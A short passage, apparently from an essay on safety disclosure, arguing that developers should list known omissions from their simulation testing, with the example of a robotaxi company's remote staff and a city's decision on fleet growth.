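Known omissions from the simulation are the easiest item to leave out, because a developer gains little by disclosing them. The list can include situations the developer considered but didn't simulate, with the fallback for each, though it can't include those nobody has thought of. If a robotaxi company discloses that it didn't simulate its remote staff, a city can ask how many are on duty before it lets the fleet grow from 500 cars to 800.
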